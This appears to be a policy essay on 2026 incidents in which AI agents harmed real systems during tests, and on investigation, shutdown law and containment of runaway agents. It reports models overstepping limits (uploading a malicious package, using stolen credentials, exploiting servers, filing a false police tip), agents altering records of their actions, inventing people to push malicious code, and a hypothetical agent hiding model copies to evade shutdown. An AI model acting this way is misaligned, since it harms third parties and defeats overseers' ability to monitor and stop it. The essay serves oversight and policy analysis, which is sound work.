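- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further in.
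- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the machine had "no connection" to the test, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

In July Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or judgement. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had been run.

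In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, the research organisation that had also reviewed the Hugging Face breach, found a set that the July search had missed. These showed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those and found no other case as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four intrusions happened in the same partner's tests.

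Anthropic reviewed the lower-risk tests last. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the police tip and other actions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. One model could not reach a tool on a university's website, so it found a flaw in the server and ran commands there. Another took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Others used link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages they could fetch. A model had also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

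Anthropic judged that all this had "minimal real-world impact" and, as far as it knew, had not involved customer data. It considered most of the actions a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic is probably right about the impact, but it can take little credit for keeping it small. Novaknown argues that in Philadelphia the harm was small only because of the police department's spam filter.

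Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It had already built a tool that blocked every case in the report when staff tested it. This is a reasonable start, but a tool built with those cases in mind ought to catch them, and it may miss future cases that look different.

### Who could check Anthropic's account?

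Anthropic wrote Claude's instructions, ran the test and holds the transcript, and it might have had to pay damages if the tip had harmed somebody. The police had only Anthropic's word for what happened, although its explanation is easy to believe, since the page was chosen at random and nobody at the company had anything to gain from a false sighting. The police could have relied on any of four kinds of investigation.

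| Who investigates | What they can compel | How fast they work | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Its own staff and records | Days, once it starts looking | Whatever it does not search for or prefers not to publish |
| The developer and the victim together | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Hours or days, once each knows about the other | Other victims, and faults that both would rather keep private |
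| Police with a warrant | The records and devices that the warrant describes | Days to obtain the records, often months to analyse them | Incidents nobody has reported, and causes that are not crimes |
| An independent accident investigator | Records and testimony, if the law provides for it | About a month for first findings, a year or more for a full report | Incidents nobody has reported, and those too small to investigate |

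Only the developer can search millions of transcripts in the first few days, before anyone else knows there is something to find. But the results depend on what it searches for. The false tip involved no hacking, so a search for intrusions could easily have missed it. Using Claude to read the transcripts may also leave some incidents undetected, because a model that includes an invented witness when writing a form might not flag one when reading the record.

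A joint investigation can put together facts that neither side has alone. Within a day of comparing evidence, OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that they were chasing the same agents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them what to look for. Officers then found it and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it, which Anthropic could not have known on its own.

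Partners who investigate together may share an interest in a lenient conclusion. Anthropic investigated the July intrusions with Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had caused them. Anthropic said that in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture" it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That approach helps engineers speak openly, but an organisation whose credentials Claude had stolen might still want to know which company had left the connection open, because it might want to sue that company. Irregular was also conducting its own investigation, but it had as much reason as Anthropic to be careful about what it said.

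A warrant is most useful against a company that refuses to cooperate, since American companies cannot withhold records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. However, the police need probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. They might have had it in July if someone had read the tip and realised it was false. Their grounds for a warrant would have been much weaker once Anthropic had explained that no person wrote the tip, even though they needed to check that explanation. Philadelphia detectives would probably also have needed help from California or federal authorities to search a company in San Francisco.

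Even with the full transcript, detectives would be looking for somebody to charge. This false tip came from a loosely worded instruction and a model that went too far in trying to finish its task. Neither is a crime, so a detective could properly close the file without doing anything to prevent another.

### What an accident investigator would add

In the United States, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates civil aircraft accidents to establish their cause and prevent others. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and it takes charge of the flight recorders. It does not decide who must pay, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. No government appears to have created an equivalent for AI.

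Such a body would be far too slow to stop an agent or warn a victim. The international standard for aviation calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, and many final reports take longer. By then a developer may have retired the model. The developer would still have to make the first search, and the investigator would check its explanation afterwards.

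Another difficulty is the number of incidents. Airliners rarely crash, but OpenAI alone had warned more than 100 organisations by early October. An investigator of AI incidents would have to select cases, perhaps taking every intrusion that exposed private data and a random sample of the rest. It would probably not have fully investigated Anthropic's false police tip, since nobody read it. Sampling would still be useful, because a developer could not know in advance which of its explanations the investigator would check.

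METR already does some of this work, but only by invitation. In July Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to run the models. METR could not have demanded either kind of access. The invitation helped even before the review began, because Anthropic found the fourth intrusion while preparing for it. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre who now works at the oversight lab Transluce, told TechCrunch that the October disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Transluce would presumably like to do some of that verification, but the way the fourth intrusion was found supports his view.

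In another case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had its own copy of the evidence. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October alongside an independent report. AISI was not a neutral investigator, since it had designed the test and left the connection open. But both organisations held the same transcripts, so either would have risked being contradicted by the other if it left out something embarrassing.

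### Can only the developer interpret the records?

Developers can reply, with some justification, that an outsider would not understand the transcripts. Anthropic reran its models in altered environments and examined their internal workings to find out whether they knew that they were on the real internet. An outsider would need access to the models to do the same, and probably help from people who knew how Anthropic had trained them.

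Much of the evidence is easier to read, though, because agents often write out their reasoning in ordinary English. AISI could see from its own transcripts that Mythos 5 had gone too far. OpenAI, which employed the people who built its models, was wrong about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research corrected its explanation.

The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft, because manufacturers understand their own aircraft best. It invites the manufacturer's engineers to take part in the investigation, bars lawyers and insurers from representing the manufacturer, and writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigator could do the same, because the developer's knowledge is a good reason to include its engineers but not to let it decide what the public hears.

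### Does the threat of punishment keep developers quiet?

The other reply is that developers who expect punishment will stop searching, or stop telling anyone what they find. The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of this claim.

| Incident | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later recognised its own agents |
| German wiki takeover | Outside researchers found the posts and Reuters reported them |
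| Medicare portal intrusion | OpenAI searched its old records |
| Three intrusions by Claude | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's admission |
| Fourth intrusion by Claude | Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR |
| Mythos 5's actions in the British test | AISI reported them |
| Gemini's entry into three companies' websites | The *Wall Street Journal* approached Google |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic extended its search to lower-risk tests |

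The developers are right that a law could do the public more harm than good if it made them afraid to look for incidents. Nobody else found the Medicare intrusion, the four Claude intrusions or the police tip, and the victims might never have found them. But both companies began these searches only after the Hugging Face breach became public, and goodwill alone had not led Anthropic to read its January transcripts that month.

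The evidence on disclosure is less favourable to them. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in August, but Anthropic still disclosed its fourth intrusion in September and the police tip in October. Those officials weren't pursuing Anthropic, though, and a company that advertises its concern for safety has its own reasons to be open, so other developers might have behaved differently. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini until a newspaper approached it, even though no developer had yet been penalised for such an incident, so embarrassment may be enough to keep a company quiet. The table also leaves out every incident that a developer has hidden, and nobody knows how many there are.

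In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks an aviation rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could cover incidents that a developer finds itself and promptly reports to the victim. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, because they did not agree to take part in the test.

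The White House has so far asked for the reports without promising the reward or threatening the penalty. On 29 September, the day after Anthropic found the tip, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House, where AI leaders signed an agreement to police themselves. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", ABC News reports. Ten days later, after Anthropic's disclosure, the administration's AI task force said that notifying victims and repairing the damage was "not optional", and that it expected companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Curi and colleagues note that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that did not comply.

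The task force also called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent". Fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and Anthropic says Claude was only producing example content. An official who took the word literally would look for someone who intended to deceive, but the useful questions are why Claude could submit the form and why the police did not hear about it until October.

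## Government power to stop a model

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Users around the world lost access about nine hours after an official telephoned the company. No agent had escaped, but officials feared that people would direct the models to break into computers. Congress had never passed a law for switching off an AI model, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send to foreigners.

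### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released one of the models, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. The other, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model with fewer restrictions, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Fable's filters passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt dangerous technology.

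On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials it had found a way past the filters. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

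The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. It did not order a shutdown, but the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everybody.

The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had only asked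 the questions that ordinary defenders ask.

The public evidence favours Anthropic, but the government has not published its evidence. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

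### Is using a model an export?

The department's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had often used them to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

The letter cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that there was a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner.

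Anthropic may not be exporting anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. The customer never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

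The department could reply that foreign companies copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. Under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. A better argument for the department, from Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that an answer explaining how to build an attack tool might itself be controlled technology. But the letter named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

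Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. No court appears to have settled the matter, so officials could try to impose such controls again.

The order would not have helped in July, because it controlled which outsiders could use a model, and OpenAI's own staff were running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. At most, a similar letter would have kept foreign employees away from the test. The government had also asked OpenAI in June to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and the company released it by 9 July, just as its test agents were escaping their sandbox.

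### Two bills

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, members of both parties introduced two bills that would create a shutdown power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The printed text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, so its drafters had finished that version before the public knew about OpenAI's agents.

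| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
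| Length of an order | No fixed limit | 45 days for a provisional order, then 90 days at a time |
| Review | The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and can go to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a court only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day for each violation |
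| Status | In committee in the House | In committee in the House |

Neither bill appears to have left committee by early December. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. In August, Lieu urged colleagues to pass his bill "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that sell access to very expensive models and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to remain able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend a single account. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order any of these steps if it was proportionate. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and CISA would then verify that it had.

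The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer that had trained a model above a set amount of computing power, whatever its revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the company from developing, releasing or internally using the model. Officials would normally have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem first, but they could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. Independent organisations that assess the largest developers would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it.

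### Would either bill have applied to the July breach?

Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the breach seems to depend on its exclusion for testing. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended, and under the bill a company can lose control of a model without anybody suffering a loss. But the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when they reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to tests that have no effects outside the test environment.

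Officials would also have needed to know who chose the goal. If a gang had directed an agent to attack Hugging Face, the agent would have been doing what its operator intended, which would not have been a loss of control under the bill. The Secretary would need something close to a finding of autonomy before using this trigger, and that is hard to get during an attack. Two other triggers apply regardless of who set the model to work. The first covers a model that interferes with its own shutdown, and the second covers a model that hides its actions from monitoring. OpenAI's agents altered records of what they had done, so the second trigger might have applied without the exclusion for tests.

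The FRONTIER Act handles both points better. It has no general exclusion for tests. Its list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, escape from a developer's control, and help for people making cyber weapons, so the Secretary could act without deciding whether a person was behind the attack.

The July breach did far less than a billion dollars in damage, so to use this power the Secretary would have had to argue that much worse harm was likely. Other companies download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder who tampered with them could have spread the damage widely. But the agents are not known to have tried this, and it would have been hard to show that the risk was imminent. A similar breach at a company that ran hospital systems might reach the threshold.

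Neither bill would have helped before 20 July, because an order has to name a developer and nobody knew which one. After that date OpenAI was already stopping its agents, so the most useful provision would have been the Kill Switch Act's requirement that CISA check whether a shutdown is complete. OpenAI had missed one version of the research model, and an inspector might have found it sooner, though CISA is short of staff and would need people who understand such systems.

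The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar all federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under that act or another law that expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both as they stand, Homeland Security might have power over lesser incidents but not the worst ones.

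### Who can physically stop an agent?

A legal order works only if somebody who receives it can stop the agent. Several organisations may be able to stop part of its activity.

| Who acts | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The developer running the agent | The run, or the model's output | Programs and accounts the agent has created elsewhere |
| A compute provider | The machines it rents out | Copies on anybody else's machines |
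| A network or account provider | The agent's connections, or its use of stolen passwords and keys | The agent itself, which may look for another way in |

The developer can usually act faster than a government. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But somebody must first give the order, and in July OpenAI's agents had been out of their sandbox for ten days before staff began to stop them. Stopping a model's output also does not cancel the passwords and keys it has stolen, which another model may find and reuse, as happened at OpenAI.

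A compute provider, such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon's cloud business, can suspend a machine without understanding the agent on it. Its contracts usually let it suspend a customer whose machines are attacking others, so it may not need a government order. It should freeze the machine rather than delete it, to preserve the evidence. But a provider can't always tell which of a customer's thousands of machines is running the agent. Suspending the whole account of a large AI company might stop both the agent and a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

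In July, the cloud company Modal could have shut down the customer's application that the agents were using as a base, even without knowing whose agents they were. This would have closed one of the agents' routes to Hugging Face, but they would have kept running on OpenAI's systems.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how close different controls on computing were to being usable. They were mainly interested in a worldwide halt to AI development, but a provider trying to stop one bad agent would use some of the same tools. They found no technical obstacle to restricting machines at the data-centre level. Off switches built into the chips, and software that recognises what a machine is being used for, still needed much work.

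The bills give officials little power over compute providers. A company that only rents out machines probably falls outside the Kill Switch Act, which covers companies that operate a model and sell access to it. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind anyone who knew of it and was acting with the developer. This could include the developer's cloud supplier, but not a company whose machines an agent had broken into. Perez therefore proposes a public emergency power over computing infrastructure, along with a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent wherever one could be stopped.

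Perez also had two language models classify about 1,200 recorded incidents in which AI had done harm. In roughly 80 percent of them, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear authority. With physical machines and AI agents, there was more often no technical means of stopping them. The incidents came from a public database that anybody can add to, so they are not a representative sample of AI harms. But the result suggests that for agents, a legal power to shut them down would solve the smaller part of the problem.

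### Copies and machines abroad

Switching off a model does not stop copies of its weights from running elsewhere. OpenAI could end the July attack because the agents relied on models running on its own systems. If an agent had copied the weights to rented machines in another country, OpenAI's halt system would have stopped the other agents but not that one.

A shutdown order is also hard to enforce abroad. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained on its answers. This would stop a developer from evading an order by adjusting and renaming the model, but it would not bring someone abroad who had stolen the model within reach of an American court. The Kill Switch Act allows investigations outside the United States only where other law permits them. An American official who wanted to stop a machine in Singapore would have to ask the company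 that owned it or Singapore's government.

Models with openly published weights are even harder to stop, because thousands of people may hold copies lawfully. Barnett and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to prevent people from using powerful weights once they have spread. They mention models that would run only on particular chips as a possible safeguard, but say the technology is far from ready. In practice, a government can either protect the weights before they spread or find each machine running them afterwards.

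Lieu argued for his bill by saying that "closed-weight models", whose weights developers keep private, were already hacking other companies. The July breach was such a case, and a shutdown power would be worth having even if it covered only these models. But most ARTEX users prefer Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so an order to an American developer would not affect those users.

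### Mistaken and political shutdowns

The June order shows the harm a mistaken shutdown can do. Anthropic said it had to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. The order also barred the company's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

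Shutting down a model can also be dangerous. If a hospital or power company relies on the model, turning it off without warning may do more harm than a misbehaving agent would. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, which operators shut down in stages because an abrupt stop can release the chemicals they are trying to contain. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider measures short of a full stop, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version would have suited many of Fable's users, since Anthropic's older models were still running.

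The risk of political misuse is more troubling because better engineering does not reduce it. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the military's use of Claude. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order, even though the order set up only voluntary cooperation (*They screwed us*, 2026). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the warning. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

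Amazon gave officials a real report, and none of this proves that they invented the danger. But they might have given a company the administration favoured a week to fix the problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and suggested that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Officials have since made their standards harder to examine. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that they finished a framework for advanced models in August and declined to publish it.

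Several critics of the June order still want the government to have a shutdown power. The commentator Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thinks there was never a real bypass, but wants the White House to be able to take a model offline for a good reason. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law. Without such a law, officials in an emergency will use whatever power is most readily available, as they did in June.

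The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to repeat the June order, because the Secretary would have to give reasons, send the order to Congress within three days and prove the danger at a hearing. The Secretary could still avoid the act by describing the next dispute as a matter of foreign intelligence rather than catastrophic risk. A clause expressly barring officials from using export controls to shut down a model inside the United States would be a better safeguard.

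### How soon a court should step in

Courts have long had to decide whether to stop something before they know who is right. An injunction is a judge's order to do something or to stop doing it. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but only to prevent immediate harm that money could not repair. The order lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once. A private party who asks for one must usually put up money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong.

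The legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a judge in this position should try to keep the cost of a mistake as low as possible. In *American Hospital Supply* (1986), an appeals court turned the idea into a formula for preliminary injunctions. Adapted to a shutdown, it says that officials should stop a model if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

where P is the probability that the model is dangerous, H₁ is the harm from leaving a dangerous model running, and H₂ is the harm from stopping a safe one. If leaving it running would be 20 times as bad as stopping it by mistake, a probability of about 5 percent is enough. If the two harms are equal, officials need to be more than 50 percent sure.

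Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but the formula explains why a short, narrow order needs less evidence. Pausing one laboratory's hacking tests for a day does very little damage, so a reasonable suspicion could justify it. Withdrawing a popular model worldwide for 19 days does a great deal of damage, and officials should need much better evidence than a disputed report. But anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use the formula to justify a shutdown on almost no evidence, so Congress would be wise to require some evidence that the model in question has caused or is about to cause harm.

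Companies can't reasonably expect a full hearing before every shutdown. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a dangerous mine immediately and hear the owner afterwards, partly because officials had to respond to a request for temporary relief within five days. The Kill Switch Act also gives the Secretary five days to reconsider an order, but if the Secretary does nothing, the company's request fails.

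Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could wait much longer for a judge to review the evidence for an order. A provisional order can last 45 days, during which a court could hear only constitutional claims. The June controls lasted 18 days, so if the Secretary had imposed them under this bill, they would have ended before a judge could consider whether the evidence supported them. The department's own hearing would not fully make up for this, because the Secretary who issued the order could choose the hearing officer.

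The Kill Switch Act would let a company go to an appeals court immediately, but an order would stay in force indefinitely if the company lost or was afraid to sue. That fear is realistic. Anthropic does not appear to have challenged the June order in court, and a person familiar with the dispute told Axios that companies would not cross the White House. A customer brought the lawsuit over that order. The Act expressly gives a right of appeal only to the company that receives the order, so Congress should add one for customers who suffer serious losses.

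A better law would combine parts of both bills. Homeland Security could stop a run for a few days on evidence that an agent was out of control, without having to predict mass casualties. A judge would then have to approve any extension, as with a restraining order. Judges could appoint technical experts, and the government would have had several days to collect evidence from the developer's records. Both would help address the objection the government could raise, that judges know little about AI and might restart something dangerous.

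Fast review does not always settle a dispute. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge suspended the ban less than four weeks later because the department had not justified stopping so many rigs at once, and the department issued a new ban in July. Perez cites the drilling ban to argue that courts and agencies struggle when a catastrophe unfolds too quickly for anyone to gather the evidence. That is a good reason to make the first order to stop a model short, since officials will know more when they ask for a second.

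Somebody also has to decide when a model can restart. In June, the Commerce Department let the models back in stages after Anthropic changed its filters. An order under the FRONTIER Act would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Kill Switch Act has no such requirement, but OpenAI's experience in July suggests it should, since OpenAI's agents got out the day after the company repaired Artifactory and resumed testing.

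## Plans for an AI system with no known operator

The shutdown bills in Congress are written for cases where officials know which developer to send an order to. Officials would not know this if an agent had spread across rented and stolen computers in several countries, ran on its own copies of a model, and every company they asked said the agent wasn't theirs.

An AI system with no known operator is a hypothetical planning scenario. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026 all turned out to have an organisation running them. In February 2026, before any of those intrusions became public, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) called loss of control "a hypothetical state" and stated that there was no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for it.

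### The first hours

Early on a Saturday, a water company finds an intruder in its billing system. It disconnects the affected machines and calls the FBI and CISA, as it would after any intrusion. The same morning, a compute provider in Germany receives complaints that one of its customers is attacking other people's computers. It suspends the customer's machines and finds that the customer paid with a stolen card. The two organisations don't know about each other, and neither has much reason to suspect an AI agent, let alone one with no operator.

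Reporting rules for developers wouldn't connect the two events. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The EU code and the American state laws also depend on a developer knowing or suspecting that its model is involved. No developer does in this case, so none of the reporting deadlines would start.

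Investigators then have to identify the model. This agent runs its own copies, which makes it harder to stop than an agent using a model hosted by a company, which could find the account in its records and close it. But the copies are also evidence. Most stolen office computers lack the powerful chips a capable model needs, so the copies are probably on a fairly small number of rented servers. If the German provider preserves one of these servers instead of wiping it, investigators can compare the model's file with published models and ask developers to compare it with their private ones. If it matches a private model, the developer could at least explain how the model behaves. A match with an open-weight model would reveal little about who started the agent, because anyone could have downloaded the model.

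The FBI would probably lead this work in the United States, but it can't switch off a server in Germany. It can reach German police through the round-the-clock contact points that members of the Budapest Convention must maintain. Those contact points exist to help with criminal investigations, and China is not a member of the convention. National computer emergency teams warn each other about attacks but generally can't give orders to companies abroad. A large compute provider can suspend its own machines on the same day in every country where it operates. The fastest response across borders would therefore come from private companies, although it would not reach the stolen machines.

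Companies have organised a response to harmful software before without knowing who wrote it. In 2009, Microsoft and others formed a group to fight Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers. Each copy generated web addresses every day and checked them for instructions, so the group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to block those addresses. But many computers stayed infected for years, and an AI agent that makes its own decisions wouldn't need to wait for instructions.

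### Deciding that it is an emergency

By Saturday evening, somebody in government should be asking whether this is a national emergency, but there is no agreed test for that. A year before the Hugging Face breach, the American research organisation RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Governments and developers also did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

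Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, tried to fill this gap with a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. The analyst first lists behaviour that would be worrying, then looks for documented cases of it. Their list has seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing obedient;
- manipulating people;
- deceiving them;
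- resisting shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation;
- gradually losing good behaviour over time.

The evidence then determines the warning level. At Level 1, the behaviour has appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and Level 3 consistent patterns across different uses. At Level 4, incidents are widespread and cause measurable harm, and at Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The main recommendation is for organisations to monitor the indicators and agree on their responses before the level rises.

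In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. One of them, from the British government's hacking test, shows how hard the levels are to apply. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing people who pressed the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The Institute found three indicators in this single case, which is one of the listed signs of Level 4. The Level 2 rating is reasonable if Level 4 requires all of its signs, since the agent did no known harm and such incidents were not widespread, but it was too low if one sign is enough. An official told to wake a minister at Level 4 would need to know which reading is right.

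The indicators would be less useful for an agent with no known operator, because to apply them responders need to see how the agent behaves and know what it was supposed to do. Only a developer's records are likely to show that an agent is scheming or has misunderstood its goal. On Saturday, responders could see that something was taking over computers without permission, which criminal gangs also do.

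Senior European officials had trouble deciding when to act in simulated AI cyberattacks, even when they knew who was attacking. In three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that without agreed triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second half, criminals gained access to an equally capable open-weight model, and the governments lost even the influence they had over FlowGPT's developer.

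### Cutting off an agent that nobody owns

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with AI systems that are already outside anyone's control. It sorts possible disasters into types and matches a response to each, mostly by analogy with stock-market trading halts, emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors and Cold War plans for escalation.

It first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. No response plan helps in the impossible cases, so only preparation can help, such as giving power stations physical off switches that people control. In the costly cases, the response has two stages. Containment deprives the system of the computers, networks or power it needs. Neutralisation then removes the system before anybody restores those services, so that it can't start again. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent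 that hides pieces of its model on people's home devices, along with a program that follows the news and reassembles the model when the restrictions end.

Containment comes in three classes:

- Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most;
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centres or disrupt networks;
- Class 2 measures shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

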